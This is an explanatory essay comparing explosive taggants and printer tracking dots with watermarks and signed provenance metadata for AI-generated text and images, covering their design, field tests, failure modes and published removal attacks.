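# What explosive taggants and printer tracking dots teach about mandatory marking of AI output

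## What taggants, printer codes and AI watermarks are meant to do

Mandatory marking means building an identifying sign into every unit of a mass product, because a law requires it or a government has persuaded the manufacturers to do it. Governments have sought such marks for explosives since the 1970s. In the mid-1980s, Xerox and Canon developed one for colour copiers and laser printers, amid fears that people would use the machines to counterfeit banknotes. In the last few years, governments have also sought marks for the output of generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request). Nearly everyone who buys dynamite, prints a page or asks a model for a picture has an ordinary reason, but a few people build bombs, copy banknotes or pass off fabricated pictures as photographs. Nobody can tell in advance which items those few will use, so the mark goes into all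 of them.

### The marks and their readers

The tracing mark in explosives is the identification taggant, a coded particle that the manufacturer mixes in so that police can learn from bomb debris who made the explosive and when. The design with the longest record, originally from the 3M Company, is a chip of layered plastic roughly a millimetre across, coded by the order of its colours. One outer layer responds to a magnet and another glows under ultraviolet light, which helps investigators find the chip in rubble, according to the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998). The usual dose is about half a gram of chips per kilogram of explosive. In *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), a study for the US Senate, Congress's technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, expected field teams to bag the debris and leave the sorting and reading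 to a laboratory. But the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), the federal agency that sponsored the taggant, held that investigators with some training could read the code on the spot.

A detection marker, by contrast, is a chemical that helps a sensor at an airport or a building entrance find a bomb before it goes off, typically by giving off a distinctive vapour. It does not identify anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment called both additives "taggants", which can be confusing. The National Research Council's *Black and Smokeless Powders* (1998) uses "marker" only for detection and "taggant" only for identification, which is clearer.

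A printer code is a pattern of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers and copiers add to each page. The manufacturer builds it into the machine, and users have no say in it and usually don't know about it. The dots repeat across the sheet, so a fragment of a page can be enough to recover the code. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, worked out the pattern on one line of Xerox printers by comparing test pages sent in by its supporters. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the dots on those machines record the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Their stated purpose is to catch counterfeiters, under an arrangement between manufacturers and the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code. After EFF published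 its method, anyone with a blue light and a magnifying glass could read it, at least on that product line.

AI output can carry two kinds of mark, watermarks and provenance metadata. A watermark is a signal in the content itself. In text, the software that runs the model favours some plausible next words over others according to a secret key, and a detector with the key checks for that bias. In a picture, the signal is a faint pattern spread over the pixels. Provenance metadata is a digitally signed record, attached to the file, of how someone made it and with what tool. The best-known format is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. The company that runs the model or sells the editing software adds the mark. Anyone with suitable software can read the signed record while it stays attached, but usually only the company with the key and those it supplies with a detector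 can read a watermark. Police may find both useful, but lawmakers also intend them for ordinary people who wonder whether a picture is real.

### Three messages

How a mark can be used depends on how specific it is. The least specific marks show only what kind of thing something is, for example that a bag contains plastic explosive or that an image came from an AI system. More specific marks, such as identification taggants, identify a maker or a batch. The most specific identify a machine or a user, as a printer's serial number does, or as an AI watermark would if the company included an account number in it.

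| Message | Explosives | Colour printing | AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Detection marker | No equivalent | "Made by AI" watermark or metadata |
| Maker or batch | Identification taggant | Make of printer, through the serial number | Metadata naming the tool; watermark under one company's key |
| Machine or user | Only if one buyer took the whole batch | Printer code | Account-level watermark |

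The choice of technology leaves open how much information a mark carries. One US manufacturer already dyes some granules of its gunpowder red, blue or green, and the colour identifies only the product line. The National Research Council sketched a scheme for powders in which every can would have its own combination of particles. The plastic chip could work at several levels in between. The Office of Technology Assessment costed one programme with a new code for each product each year, another with a new code for each production shift, and a third with a new code for every 10,000 pounds of explosive. A finer code has more forensic value but costs more and puts a greater burden on the manufacturer. The same trade-off applies to AI watermarks, since a signal that means only "synthetic" can be simpler than one that encodes an account number.

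How precisely a batch code identifies the buyer depends as much on how the product is distributed as on the code itself. If a manufacturer ships a whole batch of explosives to a single mine, the code identifies that mine. The same sort of code on gunpowder is much less specific, because a 2,000-pound lot may go through distributors and shops to more than a thousand customers. Similarly, if each AI company has its own watermark key, detecting a company's watermark shows both that a picture is synthetic and whose model produced it.

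Arguments about marking often use evidence about one kind of message to support claims about another, where it doesn't apply. Good results from detection markers at airports are no reason to expect that identification taggants will lead investigators to bombers. EFF objects to printer codes because they help governments find dissenters. That objection is strong against a watermark that contains an account number, but weak against one that records only that an image is synthetic.

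### From a mark to a person

A mark that only shows what kind of thing something is has served its purpose once somebody reads it correctly. For a tracing mark to be useful, it must survive, somebody must recover it, and a detector must read it correctly. The reading must then match a record that leads to a person, and the result must add something to the other evidence.

The engineers' part of the problem is making the mark survive. A detonation very briefly reaches around 3,000 °C and about a million pounds per square inch, but the National Research Council accepted that a well-designed taggant particle can survive it. An AI mark has to survive cropping, compression, paraphrase, and websites that strip metadata from uploaded files.

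Taggants help only if investigators look for them. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that police would not use them in bombings with no casualties and little damage, because they would not spend laboratory time on those cases. Reading the code can also produce errors. Some taggant designs put the whole code in each particle, but others spread it over a mixture of ingredients. The National Research Council pointed out that a bomber who poured two cans of powder together would presumably destroy the second kind of code.

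Tracing a marked product also requires records kept separately from the mark. Without them, even a perfectly legible code leads only to the factory. The taggant bill before the Senate in 1979 would have required manufacturers and distributors to record where each coded batch went. No such trail existed for gunpowder then or two decades later. The company whose procedures the National Research Council examined kept lot numbers indefinitely, but the trail stopped when the cans left for distributors or shops. Most states imposed no requirements on people buying small amounts.

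Even with good records, tracing a taggant produces only a list of the last legal purchasers. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the list would run from one name to about a hundred for high explosives, usually near the low end, and to over a thousand for some gunpowder. Yet the material it sent with a taggant questionnaire to some 950 police chiefs mistakenly implied that a taggant would identify a single last legal purchaser. Bombers also steal explosives, and then the name on record is that of the theft victim. A printer's serial number has the same limit, since it identifies a machine that a whole office may share. So does an AI account that someone opened under a false name or took over from its owner.

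How useful the list is depends on the other evidence in the case. The National Research Council illustrated this with two hypothetical investigations. In the first, chemists identify the brand of powder in a bomb, but eight local shops have sold thousands of pounds of it in the past year, and a clerk remembers only that a man with a possible motive once bought some kind of powder. A judge would probably refuse a search warrant. In the second, a taggant narrows the powder to 100 pounds that went to two shops. Their registers show three buyers, including the same man, who bought his two weeks before the blast. A judge might well grant the warrant in this case. The taggant alone doesn't prove anything against him, but it helps justify a search that may find proof.

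Taggants can also provide evidence when nobody kept a sales register. If police already have a suspect and find leftover powder in his house, they can compare its taggants with those from the scene, and a match is circumstantial evidence. They can likewise compare the code on a printed page with the code from a suspect's printer, if they have access to it. Because these comparisons require a suspect, they help to convict people more than to find them.

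A chain like this can fail often even if each step usually works. To take illustrative odds, if each of the five steps up to a named person succeeds four times in five once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about a third of the time. The Office of Technology Assessment looked for data to calculate how many bombings taggants would solve or deter, and "found this an impossible task".

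### How the chain breaks

Removal means making the mark unreadable while keeping the item usable. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a bomber could use a magnet to remove the original 3M taggants from a powdery explosive in less than an hour. The taggants had a magnetic layer to help investigators recover them after an explosion. Leaving that layer out of some taggants would keep a magnet from removing them all, but would make the investigators' search somewhat harder. AI watermarks involve a similar trade-off. A detector open to everyone lets readers check a picture, but it also lets someone trying to remove the watermark check whether their latest edit worked.

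Forgery means putting a mark where it does not belong or making it point to the wrong source. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that if the chemical used in detection markers were too easy to make, people could produce it illegally and use it against the sensors. With AI marks, someone may want to attach a false record of camera origin to a fabricated picture, or add a "made by AI" mark to a genuine photograph that embarrasses them.

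Substitution means using an unmarked product instead of tampering with the mark. A bomber could use homemade explosives, black-market purchases, stock from before the taggant law, or ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil, a cheap blasting agent that the government did not plan to tag. A forger who knows about the yellow dots can look for a machine that does not print them. For AI, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, along with the parts of the software that add the mark.

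A false positive is an unmarked item that a detector reports as marked. The National Research Council gave the example of gypsum, which is blasted from quarries and made into wallboard. If taggants from the quarry survived the processing, the walls of a bombed building would shed particles that had nothing to do with the bomb. In two of the five controlled test explosions that the Office of Technology Assessment arranged in vehicles, the laboratory found a contaminant among the two dozen or so genuine taggants. The contaminant did no harm because the genuine taggants outnumbered it, but a watermark detector checking a single short paragraph has less evidence to use.

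These failures hurt different people. Removal or substitution leaves the investigator about where he would have been without a marking scheme, except that he may wrongly take the missing mark as a sign of innocence. Forgery and false positives give a definite but wrong answer, which can implicate someone who bought dynamite for a quarry or wrote her own essay.

### Chronology

- 1977–80: In a pilot for ATF, four US manufacturers put 3M taggants into 6.4 million pounds of packaged explosives, according to the National Academies.
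- February 1979: Senator Abraham Ribicoff and fifteen colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 333* (1979), an anti-terrorism bill that would have required both a detection marker and an identification taggant in explosives.
- 1980: Switzerland began to require identification taggants in the explosives its industry manufactured.
- 1981: US funding for taggant research ended, Congress having chosen not to adopt a taggant programme.
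- Mid-1980s: Xerox and Canon developed the printer code.
- April 1996: The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act generally outlawed plastic explosives without a detection marker, as ATF's *Plastic Explosives Reminder* explains, and ordered a new study of tagging, in a section reprinted in the National Research Council's *Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials* (1997).
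- 1998: The National Research Council published two reports in response, one on gunpowders and one on high explosives, and in the latter the National Research Council advised against requiring identification taggants for the time being.
- 2004–05: Printer codes became public knowledge through a Dutch counterfeiting investigation, and EFF decoded one of them the following year.
- 2025–26: Legal duties to mark AI output took effect in China and then in the EU.

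### Where the cases differ

An explosive is destroyed in use, while a file can be copied without limit, and this affects how easily their marks can be removed or recovered. A bomber can remove the taggants only before the blast, since afterwards the particles lie in a place that the police control. Anyone who holds an AI-generated picture can make a thousand copies, attack the watermark differently in each, and publish one in which it is no longer detected. But investigators can recover only a limited amount of debris from a bomb scene, whereas a single intact copy of a file, perhaps on the server of the company that produced it, preserves the whole mark. A printed page falls between the two, because the original sheet keeps its dots but a scan or retyped copy may not.

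The marks also differ in how often anyone needs to read them. American industry made about four billion pounds of explosives a year in the late 1970s, and ATF counted 1,037 explosive bombings in 1977 and 896 in 1978, so almost no taggants would ever have been read. Printer codes are similar, since the Secret Service says it consults them only in counterfeiting investigations. When marks are read this rarely, the reading procedure can be slow and expensive. A label meant to inform the public has to work cheaply on huge numbers of ordinary items, most of them harmless, and at that volume even a low false positive rate produces many wrong answers.

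Taggants and printer codes also differ from AI marks meant to inform the public in who uses them. They serve investigators, who have laboratories, other clues, and eventually a court to test their conclusions. Forensic experts from the United States, Canada, England and Switzerland all told the National Research Council that a taggant would be one clue among many. Someone scrolling past a video has only a few seconds and the label, or its absence, to go on. Secrecy helps investigators because people seldom tamper with a mark they have never heard of, and the printer code stayed secret for years. An AI mark meant to inform the public can't be secret, because people have to know it exists and have some way to read it.

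## Tests of taggants in explosions and in explosives

A taggant helps police only if it is still readable after the blast, and no manufacturer wants one that makes explosives more dangerous to mix, store or handle. In the late 1970s, US researchers tested the 3M chip for both survival and safety. It survived most of the test explosions, but twenty years later it was still unclear whether it was safe in every kind of explosive.

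### The particle

The chip in the US tests measured about 0.4 millimetres at its widest and had eight layers of melamine plastic, one of which contained iron powder to make it magnetic. Microtrace, which took over the design from 3M, sold a larger version in the 1990s. The designers ruled out colour pairs that are hard to tell apart when next to each other. That left about six million codes, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

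The dose of taggant can be as low as 0.025 percent of the explosive's weight, half the usual amount, according to the National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998). Explosions break the taggant chips, but the chips tend to crack across their layers rather than between them, so a fragment still shows the whole sequence, according to Swiss scientists cited in the National Research Council's *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998).

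### Finding it again

The Swiss forensic service has a well-documented method for recovering taggants. At detonation, a wave of low pressure sucks light material such as wrapping paper and taggants into the crater, while heavy pieces such as timer parts fly far away. The scientists therefore take samples within three to five metres of the crater's centre, and vacuum the centre itself. They sieve the debris into four size fractions and draw a magnet through the finest. They put what the magnet picks up into a dense salt solution, where the plastic taggants float and can be skimmed away from heavier magnetic grit. A microscope is enough to read the taggants' colour code. The scientists then check the code against their files and a stored sample of the explosive, and ask the manufacturer who bought that batch.

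Investigators want to recover at least ten taggant particles. A pound of taggant in the large size that the Swiss use contains about three million particles. Half a pound of explosive at the 0.025 percent dose contains 0.000125 pounds of taggant, and 0.000125 × 3,000,000 = 375 particles. The laboratory therefore has to recover about one in 37. That margin has to cover every loss, including particles that burn, fly out of the sampled area or stay behind in the rubble. The Swiss told the National Research Council that they considered this dose marginal and would like to double it if taggants were cheaper. Smaller particles would also help. At 0.18 millimetres, a pound of taggant contains 15 million particles, so the same half pound of explosive would hold 1,875.

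Swiss casework cannot show how often taggants are successfully recovered. When the laboratory finds too few chips, it concludes that the bomber used an untagged explosive, so failures to find taggants that were present never appear in the figures, as the National Research Council pointed out. Recovery rates have to come from test explosions, where the testers know what was in the bomb.

### The pilot and the early trials

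The Aerospace Corporation, ATF's contractor, ran the largest US trial, a pilot that lasted from 1977 to 1980. Atlas, DuPont, Hercules and Independent added the chips to packaged high explosives that an ordinary detonator can set off, and miners and blasters used them in their normal work. According to the National Academies, the pilot tested adding taggants during manufacture, the record-keeping, and the procedures for recovering and reading the chips. It showed that factories could add taggants on their production lines.

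Aerospace also set off tagged charges at test sites and counted the surviving chips, and the count depended heavily on the site. With Power Primer, the most powerful commercial explosive of this class, Aerospace recovered an average of about three chips from a steel-walled chamber four feet across, compared with about 530 from a large concrete pad. The detonation was much the same in both places, but in the chamber the chips hit the steel so hard that they shattered or flattened. A survival rate for any mark, whether a plastic chip or a watermark, is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

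Half-pound charges of a weaker dynamite left more than a thousand chips under good conditions. This is more than in the worked example because the American chips were smaller and the dose was higher. Chips survived larger charges less well. After explosions of 25 pounds of Power Primer, searchers recovered 26 chips from a wet concrete pad and none from muddy ground, but each surface was tested only once. Confinement also reduced survival. Aerospace calculated that the chips would decompose in boosters, the high-energy charges that set off less sensitive explosives, and tried pressing many chips into a larger pellet. The pellets survived, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought there had been too few recovery tests to judge them.

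Early trials of searching real wreckage for taggants gave conflicting results. In ten demonstrations by ATF, searchers recovered anywhere from three chips to hundreds, sometimes only after what the Office of Technology Assessment called heroic efforts. In other trials, with the sheriff's office of Summit County, Ohio, most searches found nothing. In one, twenty men searched for an hour and a half in daylight, using blankets to make it dark enough for the ultraviolet lamp, and found no chips. Nobody had controlled or documented either series well enough to explain the difference.

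### Five vehicles at Fort Belvoir

The Office of Technology Assessment arranged five tests of its own at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on 13 September 1979. Each used about two pounds of factory-tagged dynamite in a car or pickup truck. The office's coordinators chose the explosives from a larger stock and covered them so that the searchers and the laboratory did not know which product was in which vehicle.

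Two teams searched each vehicle. The first, meant to represent a typical bomb squad, had one ATF agent and two people from outside the bureau, including a National Rifle Association representative and the head of a gunpowder company. This team received five minutes of instruction and had an hour to search. The second team, six trained ATF agents, then divided the area into a grid and searched it for about three hours. ATF's national laboratory sorted the debris.

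| Power of the dynamite | Conditions | Taggants recovered | Laboratory time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Passenger compartment | 28 | 1½ hours |
| Medium | Passenger compartment | 23 | ½ hour |
| High | Passenger compartment | 21 | 1½ hours |
| Low | Passenger compartment, then fire and firefighting | 23 | 3 hours |
| High | Engine compartment | 26 | 4 hours, after 5 hours of preliminary work |

The laboratory wanted more than 20 chips, which Aerospace's statisticians considered highly desirable. The table therefore shows how quickly the laboratory found enough chips, not how many survived. Fire and partial confinement made the chips smaller and the sorting slower, but the power of the explosive made little difference.

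About 25 people searched the test site for a combined total of about 35 hours, in daylight and after dark, and none of them recognised a taggant there. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that ATF's procedure of searching by eye was worse than useless, because investigators who saw no taggants might become discouraged and fail to bag the debris that contained them. It also thought the weakness of searching by eye explained why the early trials had contradictory results. Most of the successful trials had included a laboratory step, while most of the failures had either skipped it or left the sorting to untrained people. The test site's soil was reportedly rich in magnetic and naturally fluorescent material, which made taggants hard to recognise there, so a search by eye might do better on a paved street.

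ATF's laboratory identified the explosives correctly from the codes, but its letter reporting the results shows two practical weaknesses. Two different Hercules dynamites, made four months apart, carried the same code, so in two of the five tests the code left two candidates. The other weakness was contamination, which in the pickup's debris came from earlier training exercises, probably through one dirty recovery kit. The resulting confusion accounted for the five hours of preliminary work.

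Only three of the five tests provide evidence about the first team's searches, and the laboratory found taggants in the team's debris in all three. In another test, the two teams' samples got mixed up when the vehicle carrying them hit a deep pothole. In the remaining test, someone stored the first team's samples separately and the laboratory never examined them. Still, three successes after five minutes of instruction suggest that collecting the debris takes little skill.

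The tests were also limited to vehicles on unpaved ground, with small charges and in mostly good weather. The programme's sponsors did much of the work. ATF supplied the vehicles, trained searchers and laboratory, and Aerospace supplied the explosives. Outsiders watched, however, and two observers from the National Rifle Association separated four of the chips themselves. The manufacturers' trade association, the Institute of Makers of Explosives, gave advice but could not take full part at such short notice. The Office of Technology Assessment claimed only a presumption that taggants could be recovered from most bombings, and some industry representatives still doubted that.

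### Safety tests

Researchers compared explosives with and without taggants in several hundred paired tests. They dropped weights on samples, rubbed them, heated them and exposed them to static electricity. The standard 3M chip caused no problem in dynamites, gels, slurries, emulsions or black powder. But the tests covered a small fraction of the hundreds of products on the market, and no product had been through the full set of tests. Nobody had tested the chemical stability of tagged black powder, and evidence on long storage was missing.

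Two products, the Hercules smokeless powder Herco and the TNT-based booster material Composition B, reacted with the taggant chips. Both decomposed faster when heated with the chips than without them. A naval laboratory repeated the Herco test and confirmed the result. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's work pointed to the chip's basic plastic as the cause, so a different coating would not fix the problem. Smokeless powders from DuPont and Olin showed no such loss of stability.

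The samples were half taggant by weight, a thousand times the proposed concentration, and were tested at temperatures up to about 120 °C. Smokeless powder would not normally get that hot in manufacture, storage or use, although booster material sometimes does in the factory. Critics said that results at such concentrations had no bearing on normal use. The National Research Council gave two reasons why the industry tests this way. A mixing error can leave a lump of additive in one place, and a high concentration can reveal within hours a slow reaction that would otherwise take years to appear. Slow reactions matter because ammunition and cast boosters may sit in storage almost indefinitely.

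The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same tests. Aerospace considered the testing of dynamites, gels, slurries, emulsions and black powder generally sufficient to start tagging them, with some further checks. It pointed out that the industry had designed the test programme itself, and that several large firms had trusted the results enough to distribute tagged explosives. It said nobody had demonstrated a hazard with the smokeless powder and the booster, but accepted that nobody had demonstrated compatibility either.

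The manufacturers wanted all the necessary tests completed before Congress considered a mandate. They said the pilot was a poor guide to ordinary production because they had made the tagged explosives with unusual care and sent them to a few selected distributors. They also believed that the pilot's terms had relieved them of liability for accidents caused by taggants, but Aerospace disputed this. Some also argued that the two failures made the chip unsafe until 3M redesigned it, and that a new design would have to undergo every test the old one had passed.

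The disagreement was largely about the burden of proof. The manufacturers had the stronger case for smokeless powder and boosters, the two products that reacted with the taggants. Passing most tests does not offset failing a critical one when failure may mean an explosion in a factory, and the Office of Technology Assessment likewise held that both products had to count as incompatible until someone resolved the problem. The pilot could not settle the objection because it included neither product. But those reactions are weak evidence against tagging dynamite, for which the tests had found no problem.

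By early 1980 the industry had stopped cooperating, which slowed the remaining work. The Office of Technology Assessment expected development and testing to last until 1983, but ATF called that estimate too pessimistic.

### The explosion at Camden

On 15 July 1979 an explosion and fire damaged a factory in Camden, Arkansas, while workers were melting down scrap high explosives. The factory belonged to Goex, an explosives manufacturer that had been testing taggants in boosters. Goex put the damage at $2 million and blamed the taggants. It said that the scrap had included tagged material and that the start of the explosion resembled the reaction of tagged booster material in its heating tests.

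Aerospace denied this account. It said that there had been no tagged booster material at the factory at the time, and that the concentration Goex alleged was in any case far too low to start an explosion, since the heating tests had used vastly more taggant. The Office of Technology Assessment had no independent knowledge of what was in the scrap and knew of no experiment on low concentrations of taggant in such mixtures.

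In the lawsuit that followed, the parties disputed whether taggants had caused the explosion, and they settled out of court. Almost twenty years later, the National Research Council reviewed the case and could not establish whether taggants had even been present. The case therefore does not show whether taggants are safe. The laboratory findings are a better guide. Independent laboratories had shown that the chip was incompatible with a TNT composition, and the Council said this problem had to be addressed before manufacturers could consider tagging TNT products.

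### Other kinds of taggant

The 3M chip had competitors from the start. Westinghouse developed a ceramic grain containing rare-earth compounds that glow at different wavelengths. It withstood more heat than plastic, and even a small piece carried the whole code. But it was gritty, and without a soft coating it made some explosives more sensitive to impact. Westinghouse stopped developing the grain because the company feared liability if a few uncoated grains got into an explosive. Another ceramic taggant, whose ingredients lost their magnetism at temperatures that identified the batch, made booster explosives more sensitive even when its grains were coated.

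In the 1990s several companies proposed marking explosives with molecules instead of visible particles. Isotag suggested replacing some of the hydrogen in a trace compound with deuterium, a heavier, non-radioactive form of hydrogen. A mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by weight, would read the code. Innovative Biosystems proposed adding a few parts per million of DNA and copying the recovered traces until there was enough to read. Biocode wanted to add small organic chemicals and detect them with specially made antibodies.

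Additions this small were attractive after the trouble with Herco and Composition B. The National Research Council thought that they would probably have little effect on an explosive's safety or performance, but it had no test data to confirm this and no good evidence that the marks would survive. Its *Taggant and Marker Concepts* (1998) summarises some trials from the companies' own presentations. Isotag reported reading its code after blowing up a ton of tagged blasting agent, but the Council's committee could not tell whether the test had been demanding enough. Innovative Biosystems reported readable DNA after burning, simulated explosions and shotgun blasts. It had also run stability and blast tests on tagged fertiliser, but the committee had not seen the results. The committee doubted that molecules as delicate as DNA would withstand the heat of a real explosion, or even some manufacturing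 processes.

Glass taggants were sturdier. A group at the University of Missouri-Rolla tested tiny glass spheres in pipe bombs and reported that they were stable up to 3,000 °C. But the National Research Council warned that any gritty material could be dangerous in the manufacture of friction-sensitive explosives such as nitroglycerin dynamite. Glass might therefore suit only some products.

The newer proposals would also have made the code harder to read. Isotopic marks require an expensive mass spectrometer, and few forensic laboratories could have handled them at the time, whereas 3M's plastic chip needs only a microscope. The alternatives might still have worked, but only the 3M chip had undergone extensive blast testing. A legislator who wanted a mandate in 1998 would have had to choose between a chip with known compatibility problems and alternatives that nobody had thoroughly checked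 for problems.

### What a test explosion leaves out

The searchers at Fort Belvoir knew that the explosive carried taggants, and a laboratory was waiting for the debris. A detective at a real scene does not know whether there are any taggants to find. The tests could establish that chips survive a certain charge in a certain place and that a trained chemist can read them. Because they ended once the laboratory had named the product and its production date, they could not establish whether the resulting list of buyers would lead to an arrest that the other evidence would not have led to.

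The pilot was too small to measure how useful taggants were. Its 6.4 million pounds, spread over about three years, came to less than one percent of the annual output of that class of explosive. Such explosives accounted for roughly 30 percent of the bombs in ATF's data, or fewer than 300 bombings in 1978. If bombers had used tagged and untagged stock in proportion to supply, only about two bombings a year would have involved a taggant. By early 1980 just one case with tagged explosives had reached court. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore had to assess usefulness by assuming that taggants worked and asking police and other experts what difference they would make. Measuring it would take years of data on bombings in a country where manufacturers tag most commercial explosives.

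## Tests of AI watermarks and signed metadata

AI marks are much cheaper to test than taggants. A laboratory can watermark ten thousand pictures, alter each in thirty ways and count how many watermarks it can still detect, so the published tests cover far more conditions than the taggant trials did. The best image watermarks survive nearly all everyday editing. Text watermarks are weaker. People who try to remove or fake a mark often succeed.

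### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A text watermark changes how the software picks tokens.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, introduced a scheme that many later ones build on. Before the model picks each token, a random number generator that depends on the preceding text splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The lists keep changing, so no word gets the bonus everywhere, but the finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

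The detector rebuilds the lists, which takes the key but not the model, and counts the green tokens. Let T be the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary that is green, and G the green tokens in the text. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, so the detector measures how far G lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, the score is z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. By the bell-curve approximation, about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. A 50-token text with the same proportion of green tokens would score only 2.1, which is why short texts are hard to judge.

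The 2023 paper proposed flagging texts with a z-score above 4, for which an approximate formula predicts a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the z-score produces more false positives than that in practice.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, is now the most prominent scheme. Google uses it for its Gemini models, and Anthropic adopted a version for its Claude models in August 2026. SynthID-Text holds a small tournament between tokens the model was already likely to choose, instead of favoring tokens on a fixed list. In a simplified one-round version, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. It uses a key and the few preceding tokens, usually four, to score each candidate 0 or 1, then picks the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. A detector with the key recalculates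 the scores and checks whether the text's tokens average more than one half.

*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the probability that the winner of one round scores 1 as 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the probability that two draws give the same token. When two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the probability is 0.625. When only one word is possible, C is 1 and the probability falls to 0.5, the same as in unmarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which the only right word is "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the watermark than prose with freer word choice. Someone else's writing that the model has only lightly proofread may carry too little to detect.

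Editing weakens the signal quickly, because each score depends on a token and the four before it. If an editor replaces 10 percent of the tokens at random, only 59 percent (0.9⁵) of the scores remain intact. Delbianco and colleagues show that the text needed for a given level of confidence grows with the inverse square of that share, so the detector needs about 2.9 times as much text. If the editor replaces 20 percent, it needs more than nine times as much.

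The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to watermark texts longer than 200 tokens. Delbianco and colleagues found in a simulation that texts of about that length could be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. They therefore want detectors to have an "inconclusive" result.

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether text carries a watermark. With printers, a civil-liberties group could decode the dots by comparing test pages. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm without the key that Claude Fable 5.1 carries the watermark Anthropic says it does. Ten versions of a published test found nothing. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in Fable but not in two Claude models that Anthropic listed at the time as unmarked. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov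 had fixed in advance. An unmarked open-weight model later produced a pattern of similar size. For now, outsiders need a company's own detector to check that it marks its text.

### How an image watermark works

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google had by then used to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder is trained to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. During training, the developers crop, compress and recolour the pictures before the decoder sees them, so the encoder has to learn a pattern that survives such changes. A limit on how much the encoder can change the picture keeps the pattern invisible.

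The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image model. The version for outside partners, SynthID-O, also carries a 136-bit message, more than enough for an account number. The developers have to compromise, because a stronger mark is easier to see and a longer message is harder to recover.

### How C2PA signs a file

C2PA calls its signed record a manifest. The camera or software records the file's origin, any edits and any use of AI in the manifest. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate ties that key to a company or product. Validation software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone changed the statements or the protected part of the file after signing.

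A valid signature shows who signed the record and that it has not changed since, but not that the record is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Their study comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

The manifest is easy to lose because it is not in the pixels. A screenshot saves what is on the screen as a new file, without the manifest. Re-encoding, as when a website compresses an upload, changes the data that the hash covers, and the software often discards the old manifest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most ways of uploading a file strip the manifest. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence that a picture is genuine or fake.

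Young and colleagues recommend using watermarks and signed metadata together. A watermark can carry an identifier that lets a validator look up a stored copy of the metadata manifest after the file has lost its own.

### Image watermarks under editing and attack

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday alterations, including crops, rotations, filters, compression and overlaid text. With the detector set to flag 0.1 percent of unmarked images, it recognised 99.98 percent of marked ones, and 99.72 percent when each alteration was at its harshest. The best rival watermark scored 90.6 and 83.4 percent. Human raters also found that SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws.

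The hidden message was slightly more fragile than the mark itself. Under the harshest combinations of alterations, the decoder recovered 89.5 percent of the message's bits correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The message is unnecessary if a watermark only has to show that AI made the content, but if it has to identify an account, a few wrong bits could point to another customer unless the message includes some redundancy.

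These results come from the developer itself and concern ordinary handling. Gowal and colleagues discuss deliberate removal at length and aim to make it too expensive for outsiders to do at scale, but they publish no success rates for it. Their test also covered only still images. They expect the lessons to carry over to audio, but describe the research on audio and video watermarks as sparse.

A watermark's resistance to compression is a poor predictor of its resistance to deliberate attack. StegaStamp, an older academic watermark, did almost perfectly in Google's tests of noise and image quality. Entrants in a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, then tried to remove it and other watermarks. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes two tracks of 300 marked images each. Entrants knew the watermarking method but not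 its settings in one track, and knew nothing about the method in the other. The organisers scored both removal and picture quality. A team that placed fifth out of 65 removed the StegaStamp mark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025).

Newer designs resist removal better. In the developers' own tests, reported in *SERUM* (2026), the detector found more than 99 percent of marks after four published removal attacks, about 90 percent after two stronger ones, and 58 percent after the most destructive one. But the tests allowed a false positive rate of 1 percent, ten times the rate Google allowed, which makes high detection rates easier to reach.

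Strong attacks on watermarks often leave visible flaws, and gentle ones tend to leave the watermark readable. *MarkNull* (2026) describes this trade-off but also presents a method meant to avoid it. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines five public attacks and argues that a picture can lose its watermark and still show signs of tampering.

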